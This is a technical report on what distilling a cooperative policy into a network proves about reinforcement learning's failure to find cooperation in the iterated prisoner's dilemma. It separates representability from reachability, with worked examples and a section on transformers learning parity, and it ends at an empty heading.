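# Representability and reachability: what a successful distillation proves about a failure of reinforcement learning

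## The distillation test and the terms needed to read it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, its reward, after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. When several agents learn side by side, each with its own reward, they can reach an outcome that is bad for all of them. The standard simple example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Repeating the game can sustain cooperation, because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. Even so, agents that learn independently usually end in mutual defection. Foerster, Chen and colleagues found this with small policies in *Learning with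 Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), and Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues found it with language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

Distillation is another kind of training, and its plain form uses no reward. It adjusts one network, the student, until its outputs match those of a second network, the teacher, whose behaviour is already fixed.

Suppose that a researcher trains a pair of agents by RL and they defect against each other in run after run. The network may be too small to represent a cooperative policy, so the researcher distils a policy that reliably cooperates into a fresh network of the same design. Two copies of this network cooperate with each other, and the researcher concludes that capacity was not the problem. The researcher might also conclude that the RL algorithm was at fault, or that the agents would have earned more reward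 by cooperating. Working out what the distillation proves about why RL failed requires a few terms that are easy to confuse, and a game small enough to solve by hand helps to distinguish them.

### The game and two policies for it

In each round both players move at the same time. The agent's reward depends on the two moves:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
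| Agent defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that matches the vocabulary of game theory to that of RL, uses the same four numbers. Foerster and colleagues instead set T, R, P and S to 0, −1, −2 and −3, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) sets them to 2, 1, 0 and −1. The order T > R > P > S, which makes the game a dilemma, is the same in all of these papers, but their scores can't be compared directly.

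The game goes on without end, and rewards count for less the later they come. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its own rewards,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is 0.9 here. The first round has weight 1, the next 0.9, the next 0.81, and all the weights together add up to 10. A steady reward of 3 per round therefore gives a return of 30. (Some authors multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$ to turn it back into an average per round, and the same 30 then appears as 3.) The partner's rewards do not enter the agent's return at all.

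A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The possible situations depend on how much the agent can remember. A policy with unlimited memory can depend on the whole history of play, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A memory-one policy depends only on the last round, so there are five situations: the start of the game and the four possible outcomes of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move first). Five probabilities of cooperating, one for each situation, therefore define the policy. Both Foerster and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents this way. To support restricting memory to one round, Foerster and colleagues cite William Press and Freeman Dyson's result that a player with a good memory-one policy can effectively reduce the game to a memory-one game.

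This report mainly uses two memory-one policies. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. Always-defect defects in every round.

| Situation | Tit-for-tat: probability of cooperating | Always-defect: probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| CC | 1 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 |
| DC | 1 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so each gets a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Two always-defect players get 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 each. When always-defect meets tit-for-tat, the defector gets 5 in the first round and tit-for-tat gets 0. From the second round on, both defect and get 1 per round, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start of the game. The defector's total return is 14 and tit-for-tat's is 9.

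| Agent | Partner | Agent's return | Partner's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |
| Always-defect | Always-defect | 10 | 10 |
| Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 |

### Weights, and two ways of changing them

In the case above, a neural network computes the policy. It takes in the situation as numbers, combines them with its weights, which are adjustable numbers, and outputs action probabilities. Parameter space is the set of all possible settings of those weights. Each point in it is one network, and so one policy.

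The smallest network that can play this game has five weights, one for each situation. A weight $\theta$ gives a probability of cooperating of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so a weight of 0 gives one half, 4.6 gives about 0.99, and −4.6 gives about 0.01. No finite weight gives exactly 1, so this network can only approximate tit-for-tat. It can do so as closely as one likes, with large positive weights for the start, CC and DC and large negative ones for CD and DD. Foerster and colleagues point out that permuting the weights inside a bigger network's layers can leave its behaviour unchanged, so a single policy corresponds to many points in parameter space.

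Training changes the weights step by step from a starting point. With random initialization, the starting weights are drawn at random, often all near zero. In the five-weight network, weights near zero give a policy close to tossing a coin in every situation. A run that starts from a different draw may end at different weights. RL and distillation differ in the rule that determines each step.

Policy-gradient RL, the family of methods in question here, changes an agent's weights $\theta$ by

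$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \delta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\big(R_t-b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action $a_t$ taken in situation $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely. $R_t$ is the discounted sum of the agent's own rewards from round $t$ onwards, and $\delta$ is the step size. The baseline $b(s_t)$ is usually an estimate of the agent's typical return from that situation. The update therefore makes an action more likely if the return that followed was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse.

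The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over games between the two agents' current policies. For memory-one policies that average has an exact formula, and both Foerster and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues used exact gradients in some of their experiments. In larger games the algorithm must estimate the average from sampled play, which adds noise. The partner's policy affects $R_t$, so the best update direction for one agent changes as the other learns, but each step treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment.

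Distillation reduces an imitation loss, a measure of how far the student's action probabilities lie from the teacher's:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{s} d(s)\sum_{a}\pi_T(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} .$$

$\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $d(s)$ is the weight given to each situation. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) compared it with two other losses on four Atari games, and it produced the best students on all four. If the teacher plays tit-for-tat, a student that tosses a coin has a divergence of 0.69 in every situation, while a student that gives the correct move a probability of 0.99 has a divergence of 0.01. Each training step moves the student's weights in the direction that lowers $L$.

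According to *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), $d(s)$ usually comes from the teacher's own play, though in principle any distribution will do. Two tit-for-tat players only ever encounter the start of the game and CC. The other three situations are off-path, meaning that they rarely or never occur when everyone follows the policy. A student trained only on such games could match its teacher perfectly on all the data and still cooperate unconditionally, even with a defector. The running example therefore uses a $d(s)$ that gives each of the five situations a weight of one fifth.

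The student's starting point matters too. Rusu and colleagues follow the usual practice of starting with an untrained network. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) also starts from random weights but trains the student by RL while it copies the teacher. Nobody could then tell which kind of training produced the result, so this method can't serve as the test, though it may well be a good way to get a strong student. In this report, distillation means copying alone.

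The RL step depends on the agent's reward and the distillation step on the teacher's probabilities, and neither quantity appears in the other step's formula. The same procedure could therefore distil always-defect into the same network, and the imitation loss would not reflect that it is the worse policy.

### Earlier uses of the same inference

Researchers drew conclusions about a network's capacity from successful distillation well before anyone applied the idea to a failure of reinforcement learning. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained networks with a single non-linear hidden layer to recognise speech sounds. A network with 8,000 hidden units, trained directly on the labelled recordings, got 23.1% of the sounds wrong. A network with the same number of hidden units, trained to match the outputs of a group of deep networks, got 21.6% wrong, slightly better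 than the 21.9% of an ordinary deep network of similar size. Ba and Caruana saw "little evidence that shallow models have limited capacity or representational power" and mostly blamed the training procedures for shallow models' weaker results.

Rusu and colleagues found something similar with RL. Their teachers were deep Q-networks, agents that learn to predict the return of each action. Students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters averaged 108% of the teacher's score over ten Atari games, although earlier work had found that small agents trained directly by reward did considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues suggest that a deep Q-network must represent a succession of policies during training, and so may need more capacity than its final policy requires.

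I would not apply either result directly to the dilemma. In speech recognition, the labels and the teacher both train the network toward the same goal, and no network is rewarded for misidentifying a sound. An Atari agent has no second learner in its environment. If direct training does worse than copying in those settings, the most likely causes are the network and the training procedure. In the dilemma, the interaction between two agents with separate rewards could also be a cause.

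### Four candidate causes

RL has ended in mutual defection, then, and there are at least four possible reasons.

1. The network cannot hold the policy. A network that receives no record of the last round has to cooperate with the same probability whatever its partner did, and no setting of its weights produces tit-for-tat. Garrido-Merchán stresses how little memory it takes to change this: one bit is enough for a policy that can sustain cooperation.

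2. Training cannot find it. Suitable weights exist, but the steps that RL takes from the starting points in use do not lead to them within the time allowed. The need for spare room during training that Rusu and colleagues describe would belong here, since it obstructs the route and leaves the final policy representable.

3. Training finds it but cannot keep it. At some point in the run both agents reciprocate, and then a noisy estimate or a change in the partner's policy carries them away again. Anyone who looks only at the final weights will miss that it happened.

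4. The reward does not favour it. Against a fixed partner, a policy that earns the highest possible return is a best response, and two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. If the cooperative policy is not a best response to itself, an agent can raise its own return by leaving it, and RL trains agents to raise their own return. The table of returns compares only two policies, whereas a best response has to do at least as well as every alternative.

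More than one of these can hold at once. An agent that gains by ceasing to cooperate will also tend to drift away from cooperation during training, so it may fail to keep the cooperative policy because the reward does not favour that policy.

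## Representability: what a successful distillation proves

A successful distillation can completely rule out one possible cause of the failure, that the network cannot represent a cooperative policy. How much it rules out depends on the teacher's policy, the situations in which the researcher compares the student with the teacher, and how closely the two have to agree.

### The definition

A network can represent a teacher's policy $\pi_T$ to within an error $e$ on a distribution $D$ of situations if

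$$\exists\,\theta:\quad \sum_s D(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\;\le\; e .$$

The symbol ∃ means "there is", KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the sum is the imitation loss, with each situation $s$ weighted by $D(s)$. The condition requires only that suitable network weights exist, however they are found, so a researcher could prove the same thing by setting the small network's five weights by hand. Distillation is a way of searching for such weights. If the search succeeds, the student's final weights are the proof, and anyone can check them by measuring the loss again.

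With five situations, the researcher can make that measurement exactly. In a larger game, the researcher has to sample situations from $D$, preferably ones the student never saw in training. If student and teacher choose the same move in all of 1,000 fresh, independent samples, the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) also defines error relative to a distribution, as the probability that the copy and the original disagree on an input drawn from it. Under its definition, a distillation algorithm succeeds only if it gets the error below a set level, with high probability, for every original in some class and every distribution. Representability requires far less, because it concerns only one teacher, one $D$ and one setting of the weights.

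An average over $D$ can hide a large error in a rare situation. If the total loss is 0.01 and each of the five situations has a weight of one fifth, the divergence in any one of them is at most 0.05, so the student makes the correct tit-for-tat move with a probability of at least 0.95 in every situation. But if CD, where the agent cooperated and its partner defected, has a weight of only 0.001, the same total loss allows a divergence of 10 in CD, and the student could retaliate with a probability of only 0.00005. For a total loss of $e$, the divergence in situation $s$ can be as large as $e/D(s)$, and it has no limit where $D(s)$ is zero.

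### The student that always cooperates

When two error-free tit-for-tat teachers play each other, the only states that occur are the start and CC, so $D$ is zero on every other state. A student that always cooperates therefore has zero imitation loss. Against a copy of itself, this student earns 30, the same as tit-for-tat does. Against a player that always defects, it earns 0 in every round, while the defector earns 5 per round, or 50 in total.

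Other policies also fit the data perfectly. In the five-weight network, each situation has its own weight, so training on these games never changes the weights for CD, DC and DD. If those weights started near zero, the student still cooperates about half the time in those situations.

| Student's policy | Loss on the teachers' games | Return with its own copy | Return against always-defect | Defector's return |
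|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 30 | 9 | 14 |
| Cooperates at the start and after CC, otherwise tosses a coin | 0 | 30 | 4.5 | 32 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

A partner who cooperates with any of these students gets 30. A partner who always defects gets much less than that against tit-for-tat, slightly more against the coin-tosser and much more against the unconditional cooperator. A researcher would naturally report the imitation loss and the score with a copy, but neither number distinguishes the three policies.

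The test can miss the defect it was meant to detect. A network with no record of the last round cannot represent tit-for-tat, but it can learn to cooperate always. Since the teachers always cooperate in their games with each other, its loss on those games can be arbitrarily close to zero. If $D$ gives all five situations equal weight, such a network does best by cooperating with probability 0.6 everywhere, because tit-for-tat cooperates in three of the five. Its loss is then 0.67, only slightly below the 0.69 it would get by cooperating with probability 0.5.

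The problem also arises outside the prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) studied a mediator that learns to recommend actions to a group of agents by copying an expert. They constructed a game in which the learner matches the expert exactly in every situation the expert visits, yet an agent gains more by ignoring the learner's recommendations than by ignoring the expert's. The difference grows in proportion to the length of the game. No amount of data from the expert's own play would help, because the agent that deviates leads the group into a situation the expert never enters.

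*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that if the experts play a Nash equilibrium and visit every situation, an exact copy of their behaviour is the same equilibrium. If they leave some situations unvisited, an agent may be able to gain on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating from the copy, which is the largest possible gain up to a constant factor. The unconditional cooperator fits this result. Its partner gains 2 per round by defecting, which comes to 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 200 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

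### Supplying the missing situations

In a small game, the researcher can list every situation and query the teacher on each, but in a larger game the researcher needs a way to generate off-path situations.

The easiest way to record all five situations is to add noise to the teachers' play. Suppose that each tit-for-tat teacher moves at random 5% of the time, and so makes the wrong move 2.5% of the time, and that the game ends with a probability of 0.1 after each round. About 63% of the recorded situations are then CC, 10% are starts, CD and DC make up nearly 12% each, and DD makes up about 4%. CD and DC are this common because one wrong move makes the two teachers take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. The training target has to be the teacher's intended probabilities, not the accidental move. Rusu and colleagues let their Atari teachers take 5% of actions at random,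 but they recorded the teacher network's outputs for all the actions, so random moves never became training targets.

Another source is the student's own play. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, an algorithm that first trains a student on the expert's games. The student then plays, the expert labels each situation that came up with the action it would have taken, and a new student trains on all the data so far. This corrects mistakes that lead the student into unfamiliar situations, but it may do nothing for the unconditional cooperator. Once a student has learned from error-free games to cooperate at the start and after CC, two copies of it will only ever meet those two situations, so the expert has nothing new to label. Student-generated games help more if they begin before any other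 training, when the student chooses almost uniformly at random and all four outcomes are about equally common.

The demonstrations lack a partner that departs from the policy. Games between the tit-for-tat teacher and always-defect produce CD once and DD from then on, but never DC, where the agent has defected and its partner has cooperated. A student could therefore match the teacher in self-play and against defectors yet never return to cooperation. A partner that moves at random produces all four outcomes in equal shares. Tang and colleagues offer two algorithms for the general problem, and both have a similar requirement. One assumes that the demonstrations cover the relevant situations, and the other assumes that the learner can query the expert.

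### How small errors add up

Even with full coverage, $e$ is never exactly zero, and a small error per move can become a large one over a long game. Ross and colleagues consider a student that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, in a task of $T$ steps where each step costs between 0 and 1. The student's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$, and in some problems the excess does grow with the square of $T$. One mistake takes the student to situations outside its training data, where it may keep making mistakes. For discounted games with $n$ players, Bergerault and colleagues give a bound of the same form, $n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ measures the difference in action probabilities and the rewards are on a standard scale.

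In the dilemma, two students that each make the correct tit-for-tat move with probability 0.99 in all five situations have an imitation loss of 0.01. Each earns 29.0 out of a possible 30 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but 253 out of a possible 300 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The horizon is ten times longer in the second case and the shortfall is nearly fifty times larger, though the policy and its imitation loss are the same.

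Training on student-generated situations usually improves the guarantee. Ross and colleagues show that the excess cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong move can add to later costs if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An expert that recovers quickly has a small $u$. Tit-for-tat does not recover. After one slip, two perfect tit-for-tat players alternate between exploiting and being exploited for the rest of the game, and each loses an average of half a point per round. So $u$ grows with $T$, and the bound is no longer an improvement. This weakness comes from the teacher, so a teacher that sometimes forgave a defection would be more useful for the same capacity test.

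### Evidence from Atari and later comparisons

Rusu and colleagues gave the classic demonstration that a much smaller network can represent a policy found by RL. Their teacher networks had up to 1.69 million parameters. Students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters outscored their teachers, and students with 113,000 and 62,000 parameters averaged 102% and 84% of the teachers' scores. Each student learned from 500 hours of teacher play, but the test games began from positions that human experts had reached, so the scores do not depend only on the teachers' usual openings.

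A student's score is a less direct measure of how closely it copies its teacher than its imitation loss. On the game Q\*bert, a student of the same size as its teacher reached 155% of the teacher's score, so unless the difference was due to chance, the student was not an exact copy. The result proves that the network can represent a good policy for Q\*bert, but it is weaker evidence that the network can represent the teacher's policy.

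In most later comparisons, the student's games were better training data than the teacher's. In *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019), Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues distilled policies in 1,000 random grid worlds, which are small mazes. The student stored a separate set of action probabilities for each position. Students that learned from their own games needed about a third as many steps to reach the teacher's performance as students that learned from the teacher's games. Sampling positions uniformly copied the teacher most closely over the whole maze, but took about ten times as many steps as using the student's games. The teacher's games were better only for matching the teacher along the teacher's own path.

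*Proximal Policy Distillation* reports a similar comparison for neural networks, using pure copying as the baseline for its own method. The scores below are fractions of the teacher's score. Procgen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and the students were tested on levels they had not seen before.

| Student network | Atari, teacher's games | Atari, student's games | Procgen, teacher's games | Procgen, student's games |
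|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (about a quarter of the parameters) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Same size | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Larger | 1.07 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The choice of data source made almost no difference on four simulated robots. The gaps in the table are modest, and several confidence intervals overlap. Still, the smaller Atari network seems to lose 14% of the teacher's score with one source and 6% with the other, even though its capacity is the same in both cases. Researchers are still studying which source to use for language models, and *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) trains on text from an adjustable mixture of student and teacher.

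### Why a failed distillation proves much less

Write $L^*$ for the lowest loss that any setting of the network's weights can achieve or approach. The loss at the end of distillation is then

$$L(\theta_{\text{end}})\;=\;L^*\;+\;\big(L(\theta_{\text{end}})-L^*\big).$$

Neither term can be negative, so if the sum is below $e$, $L^*$ is too, and the network can represent the policy. If the sum is above $e$, the network may be too small, or the training may have stopped short of what the network can do. Boix-Adserà separates the two terms in the same way, and in one version of the theory judges a distillation algorithm by the second term alone.

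A student that fails isn't necessarily too small, though low capacity is the natural explanation when a small student fails. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reached that conclusion about image classifiers, correctly reporting that distillation "cannot succeed when student capacity is too low to successfully mimic the teacher".

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by giving the student the same design as its teacher. The teacher's weights are then a perfect solution, so $L^*$ is zero and capacity cannot be the obstacle. They used ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, and a set of pictures in 100 categories. After the standard 300 passes through the data, the student chose the same category as its teacher for only 79% of the training pictures, and after 5,000 passes it did so for 83%. Agreement was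 lower with a different optimizer.

They then started the student at a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, the student still ended up a poor copy. At 37.5%, its agreement with the teacher rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement. So good weights existed, but training from random starting points did not find them. This is a failure of reachability, the chance that a given training process ends at the policy.

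To prove representability, a researcher can initialize the student near the teacher's weights, because the definition does not depend on where the weights came from. The only drawback is that the result provides no evidence about training from a random initialization.

Adding off-path situations to $D$ makes a success stronger evidence, but it also makes a failure more likely for reasons unrelated to capacity. Stanton and colleagues found that a larger and more varied set of training pictures made the student harder to fit. A ResNet-56, a deeper network of the same family, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 95% of the training data after they added 50,000 synthetic pictures, and on 60% when they distorted the pictures heavily.

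Copying was easy in the smallest case tested. LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on over 99% of test pictures once it had enough examples. A network for the repeated dilemma is probably closer to that case than to a ResNet, so a persistent failure to copy there would be better evidence of a limit on what the network can represent. It still wouldn't be proof, which requires an argument about every possible setting of the weights, like the calculation that no network without memory can get below a loss of 0.67. Such arguments are rarely available for large networks.

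### Whether the student is the same network

The proof covers the student's network. If that network differs from the RL agent's in its inputs, memory or numerical precision, the proof may not apply to the agent.

The teacher may have information that the student lacks, as it often does in language-model training. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) reports that some methods show the teacher verified correct answers that the student never sees. A student that succeeds anyway still proves its own capacity, but a failure may be due to the missing information. Czarnecki and colleagues give an example in which the teacher distinguishes two situations that look identical to the student, and when they add reward to the copying, the student's policy oscillates forever. If a researcher responds to such a failure by giving the student a longer record of past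 rounds, success would show that a network with the longer record can reciprocate, but leave open whether the RL agent could.

Limits on the weights also affect which policies a network can represent. If the RL code clips every weight in the five-weight network to between −2 and 2, no probability can rise above 0.88, and two copies of the best available approximation to tit-for-tat earn 24.6 each instead of 30. Rounding the weights to a coarser number format can have a similar effect. Distilling into a student trained without clipping would not reveal the restriction that clipping causes.

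Copying the weights also does not always copy the policy. Stanton and colleagues had to replace batch normalization, a standard component, because it keeps running statistics of the data it has processed, so two networks with identical weights could give different predictions. The safest check is to load the student's weights into the RL agent's code, with the same inputs, memory and number format, and measure the imitation loss there.

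## Reachability: which policies a training process arrives at

Loading the student's weights into the RL agent's code settles whether the agent's network can represent a cooperative policy, but not how likely training is to find such weights.

### The definition of reachability

Let $A$ be the training algorithm, including its loss or reward, $\mu$ the distribution of starting weights, $B$ the budget of training steps, and $\mathcal G$ the target, which is a set of weight settings. Reachability is

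$$\rho(A,\mu,B,\mathcal G)=\Pr\big[A_B(\theta_0)\in\mathcal G\big],\qquad \theta_0\sim\mu ,$$

where $A_B(\theta_0)$ stands for the weights at which the algorithm stops if it starts from $\theta_0$. The probability also covers chance events during training, such as the moves in sampled games. If there are none, $\rho$ is the share of the starting distribution that lies in the target's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends in the target. When two agents learn together, $\theta_0$ includes the starting weights of both.

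The distilled weights would make a poor target because almost no run will stop at exactly those weights, and many other settings of the weights give the same policy. Other policies may also do what the researcher wants. One candidate is grim trigger, which cooperates at the start and after CC, and otherwise defects. If every intended move has a probability of 0.99, two grim-trigger players earn 26.9 each, against 29.0 for two tit-for-tat players, and always-defect earns 14.3 against either policy. But grim trigger differs from tit-for-tat after DC, so its imitation loss is 0.93, which is worse than the coin-tosser's 0.69. A researcher who judged RL runs by their distance from the tit-for-tat teacher would count a run that arrived at grim trigger as a failure.

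The target should therefore be all weights that produce cooperative behavior. In the running example, these could be all weights for which two copies of the policy earn at least 25 each when they play each other, and always-defect earns at most 16 against a copy. The second condition excludes the unconditional cooperator.

The range of acceptable solutions also helps explain why Stanton and colleagues' students could not match a teacher with the same architecture, even though ordinary training had found the teacher's weights from a random start. Any accurate network would have been a success in ordinary training, but the students had to reproduce one particular function.

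### What failed runs prove

Suppose that 30 RL runs, each with its own random start, all end in mutual defection. If each run has probability $\rho$ of avoiding that outcome, the chance of 30 failures is $(1-\rho)^{30}$, which drops below 5% once $\rho$ exceeds 9.5%. So, with 95% confidence, $\rho$ is below about 10%. For $n$ failures and no success, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 failed runs.

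A bound of 10% is fairly weak, because a method that succeeds in 5% of runs would still fail 30 times in a row about 21% of the time.

The bound also applies only to the recipe the researcher ran, meaning one algorithm, one reward, one way of drawing the starting weights and one budget. If the 30 runs were six recipes with five runs each, the average success rate over the six is still below 10%, but any single recipe could succeed up to 45% of the time. If all 30 runs began from the same starting weights, the bound applies only to those weights.

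Successes give a lower bound on the success rate. One successful distillation in one attempt shows, at the same confidence, that imitation training succeeds at least 5% of the time, and 30 successes in 30 attempts would raise that bound to 90%. Published distillations often report a single student, and the bound then depends on how many attempts came before it.

### Three grades of evidence

| How the weights were found | What a success proves |
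|---|---|
| Someone set them by hand | The network can represent the policy |
| Imitation training from random weights | The network can represent the policy, and imitation training can reach it from such starts |
| RL from random weights | The network can represent the policy, and reward-driven training can reach it from such starts |

When the student starts from random weights, a successful distillation shows that gradient training can reach a cooperative policy in small steps from an ordinary starting point. Calling it only an existence proof therefore slightly understates the result. Hand-built weights would also prove that a cooperative policy exists, but training might never reach them. The distillation is evidence against the idea that cooperative weights are too isolated for any gradient method to find, but it does not show which way the reward gradient points along the same route.

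Distillation from pretrained weights shows less than distillation from random weights, because pretraining may already have brought the model close to the policy. A language model trained on a lot of text about reciprocity may need only a small correction to play tit-for-tat. Success then shows that imitation can reach the policy from those weights. This is still a useful comparison if the RL runs began from the same weights, but it is no evidence about training from random weights.

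The table lists the kinds of success separately because one can occur without the others. For example, weights that compute parity can exist and still be very hard to find by imitation.

### Parity and the hand-built transformer

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is whether it has an odd number of ones. Changing any one symbol changes the answer. Training a network on strings with their correct answers is a form of imitation, because if a teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduces to $-\log$ of the student's probability for that answer, which is the usual classification loss.

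Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer that computes parity in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and its attention layers take weighted averages over the positions in a string. For a string of length $n$ with $k$ ones, the first attention layer averages the symbols to get $k/n$. The network compares this with $i/n$, the code for position $i$, to mark position $k$. The second layer takes one average that gives more weight to odd positions and another that favors even ones. The difference between them is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even. The network made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

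Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers from random weights. They tried many settings, and none of the networks learned parity. The trained networks used vectors of 16 numbers, slightly fewer than the 18 that the version of the construction with normalized outputs needs as written.

To see why training might miss the constructed solution, they varied the single weight that computes $k/n$, whose correct value is 1. The loss oscillated so rapidly on either side of 1 that gradient descent would have trouble correcting even a small error. The construction's arithmetic makes this plausible. If the weight is 1.002 and the string has 500 ones, the network marks position 501 instead of 500 and gets the parity wrong. At 1.001, it divides the mark equally between the two positions, and the evidence from them cancels out.

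Whether such weights exist depends on the number of layers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length, so two layers are the minimum. It also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity without several impractical features of earlier designs, such as position codes that depend on the length of the string. A one-layer transformer that fails on long strings may therefore lack the capacity to compute parity, but suitable weights do exist for a four-layer one.

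### Why the good weights are hard to hit

One fragile construction doesn't rule out a sturdier one. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that for long strings every transformer that computes parity is fragile. They start from average sensitivity, $as_n(f)$, the number of symbols in a string of length $n$ whose change would change the answer, averaged over all strings. It is $n$ for parity, grows like $\sqrt n$ for majority (whether more than half of the symbols are ones), and is 1 for a function that reports the first symbol. For a network $f_\theta$ that answers $1$ or $-1$, their theorem is

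$$\lim_{\eta\to 0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;\mathbb E\big[(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-f_\theta(x))^2\big]\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n(f_\theta)}{n}-\ell\,e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

The average is over random strings $x$ and over changes $\Delta$ of size $\eta$ to the weights, in random directions. The last term, in which $\ell$ is the number of layers and $d$ the length of the network's internal vectors, is tiny for wide networks, so for parity the right-hand side is close to 1. A network that always answered 0, halfway between yes and no, would have a squared error of exactly 1. So on long enough strings, an arbitrarily small random change to the weights makes the network about as inaccurate as one that always answers 0.

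The theorem assumes an encoder (a transformer in which every position can attend to every other) with $d$ more than twelve times the number of layers. The string length goes to infinity before the change shrinks to zero, so at any fixed length a small enough change may be harmless. The result describes the loss around a solution, so it is indirect evidence about whether training reaches that solution.

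Training does sometimes produce a transformer that computes parity. Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on short strings, and at length 25 they collected 39 runs that had learned it. Sharpness, their measure of how much small changes to the weights alter the output, rose steeply just as the loss fell to zero, as one would expect if the run had entered a narrow minimum. They discarded the runs that failed to converge, so the 39 successes prove that $\rho$ is above zero at that length but can't be used to estimate its size. The common claim that transformers can't learn parity needs to be qualified by string length and training recipe.

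Another approach is to measure how much of parameter space computes the function. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, drew weights at random from a bounded region. They proved that, with probability 1, the resulting transformer has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of every sufficiently large length $N$ on which changing any one symbol leaves the answer the same. $D$ is the length of the internal vectors and $L$ the number of layers. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it on long strings take up zero volume.

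Their proof requires the network's score to exceed a fixed margin on every string. It also sets to zero a small constant that practical networks add to a denominator when normalizing internal vectors. If the constant is positive, the limitation is one of representability, because no weights in the region can achieve the margin on long strings for any function whose answer varies. This doesn't contradict Kozachinskiy and colleagues, who require only that the correct answer have the highest score, however narrowly.

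Kövér and colleagues call functions like parity "provably unlearnable", but the theorem proves less than that. Zero volume means that randomly drawn weights will miss the target, but training also adjusts the weights. For example, if a network has two weights $a$ and $b$ and loss $(a-b)^2$, the solutions form a line, which has zero area, yet gradient descent with small steps converges to it from every starting point. The theorem also covers the function that reports the first symbol, which Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn reliably on strings of 100 symbols.

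They attribute the difference to length, and a rough calculation supports this. With $D=128$ and $L=2$, for $N$ below about 200, the guaranteed number of strings is larger than the number that exist. "Sufficiently large" must therefore mean at least about 200 for such a network. Their transformers did fail to learn parity at length 100, so something else in the training process must have contributed.

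### Choosing the starting weights

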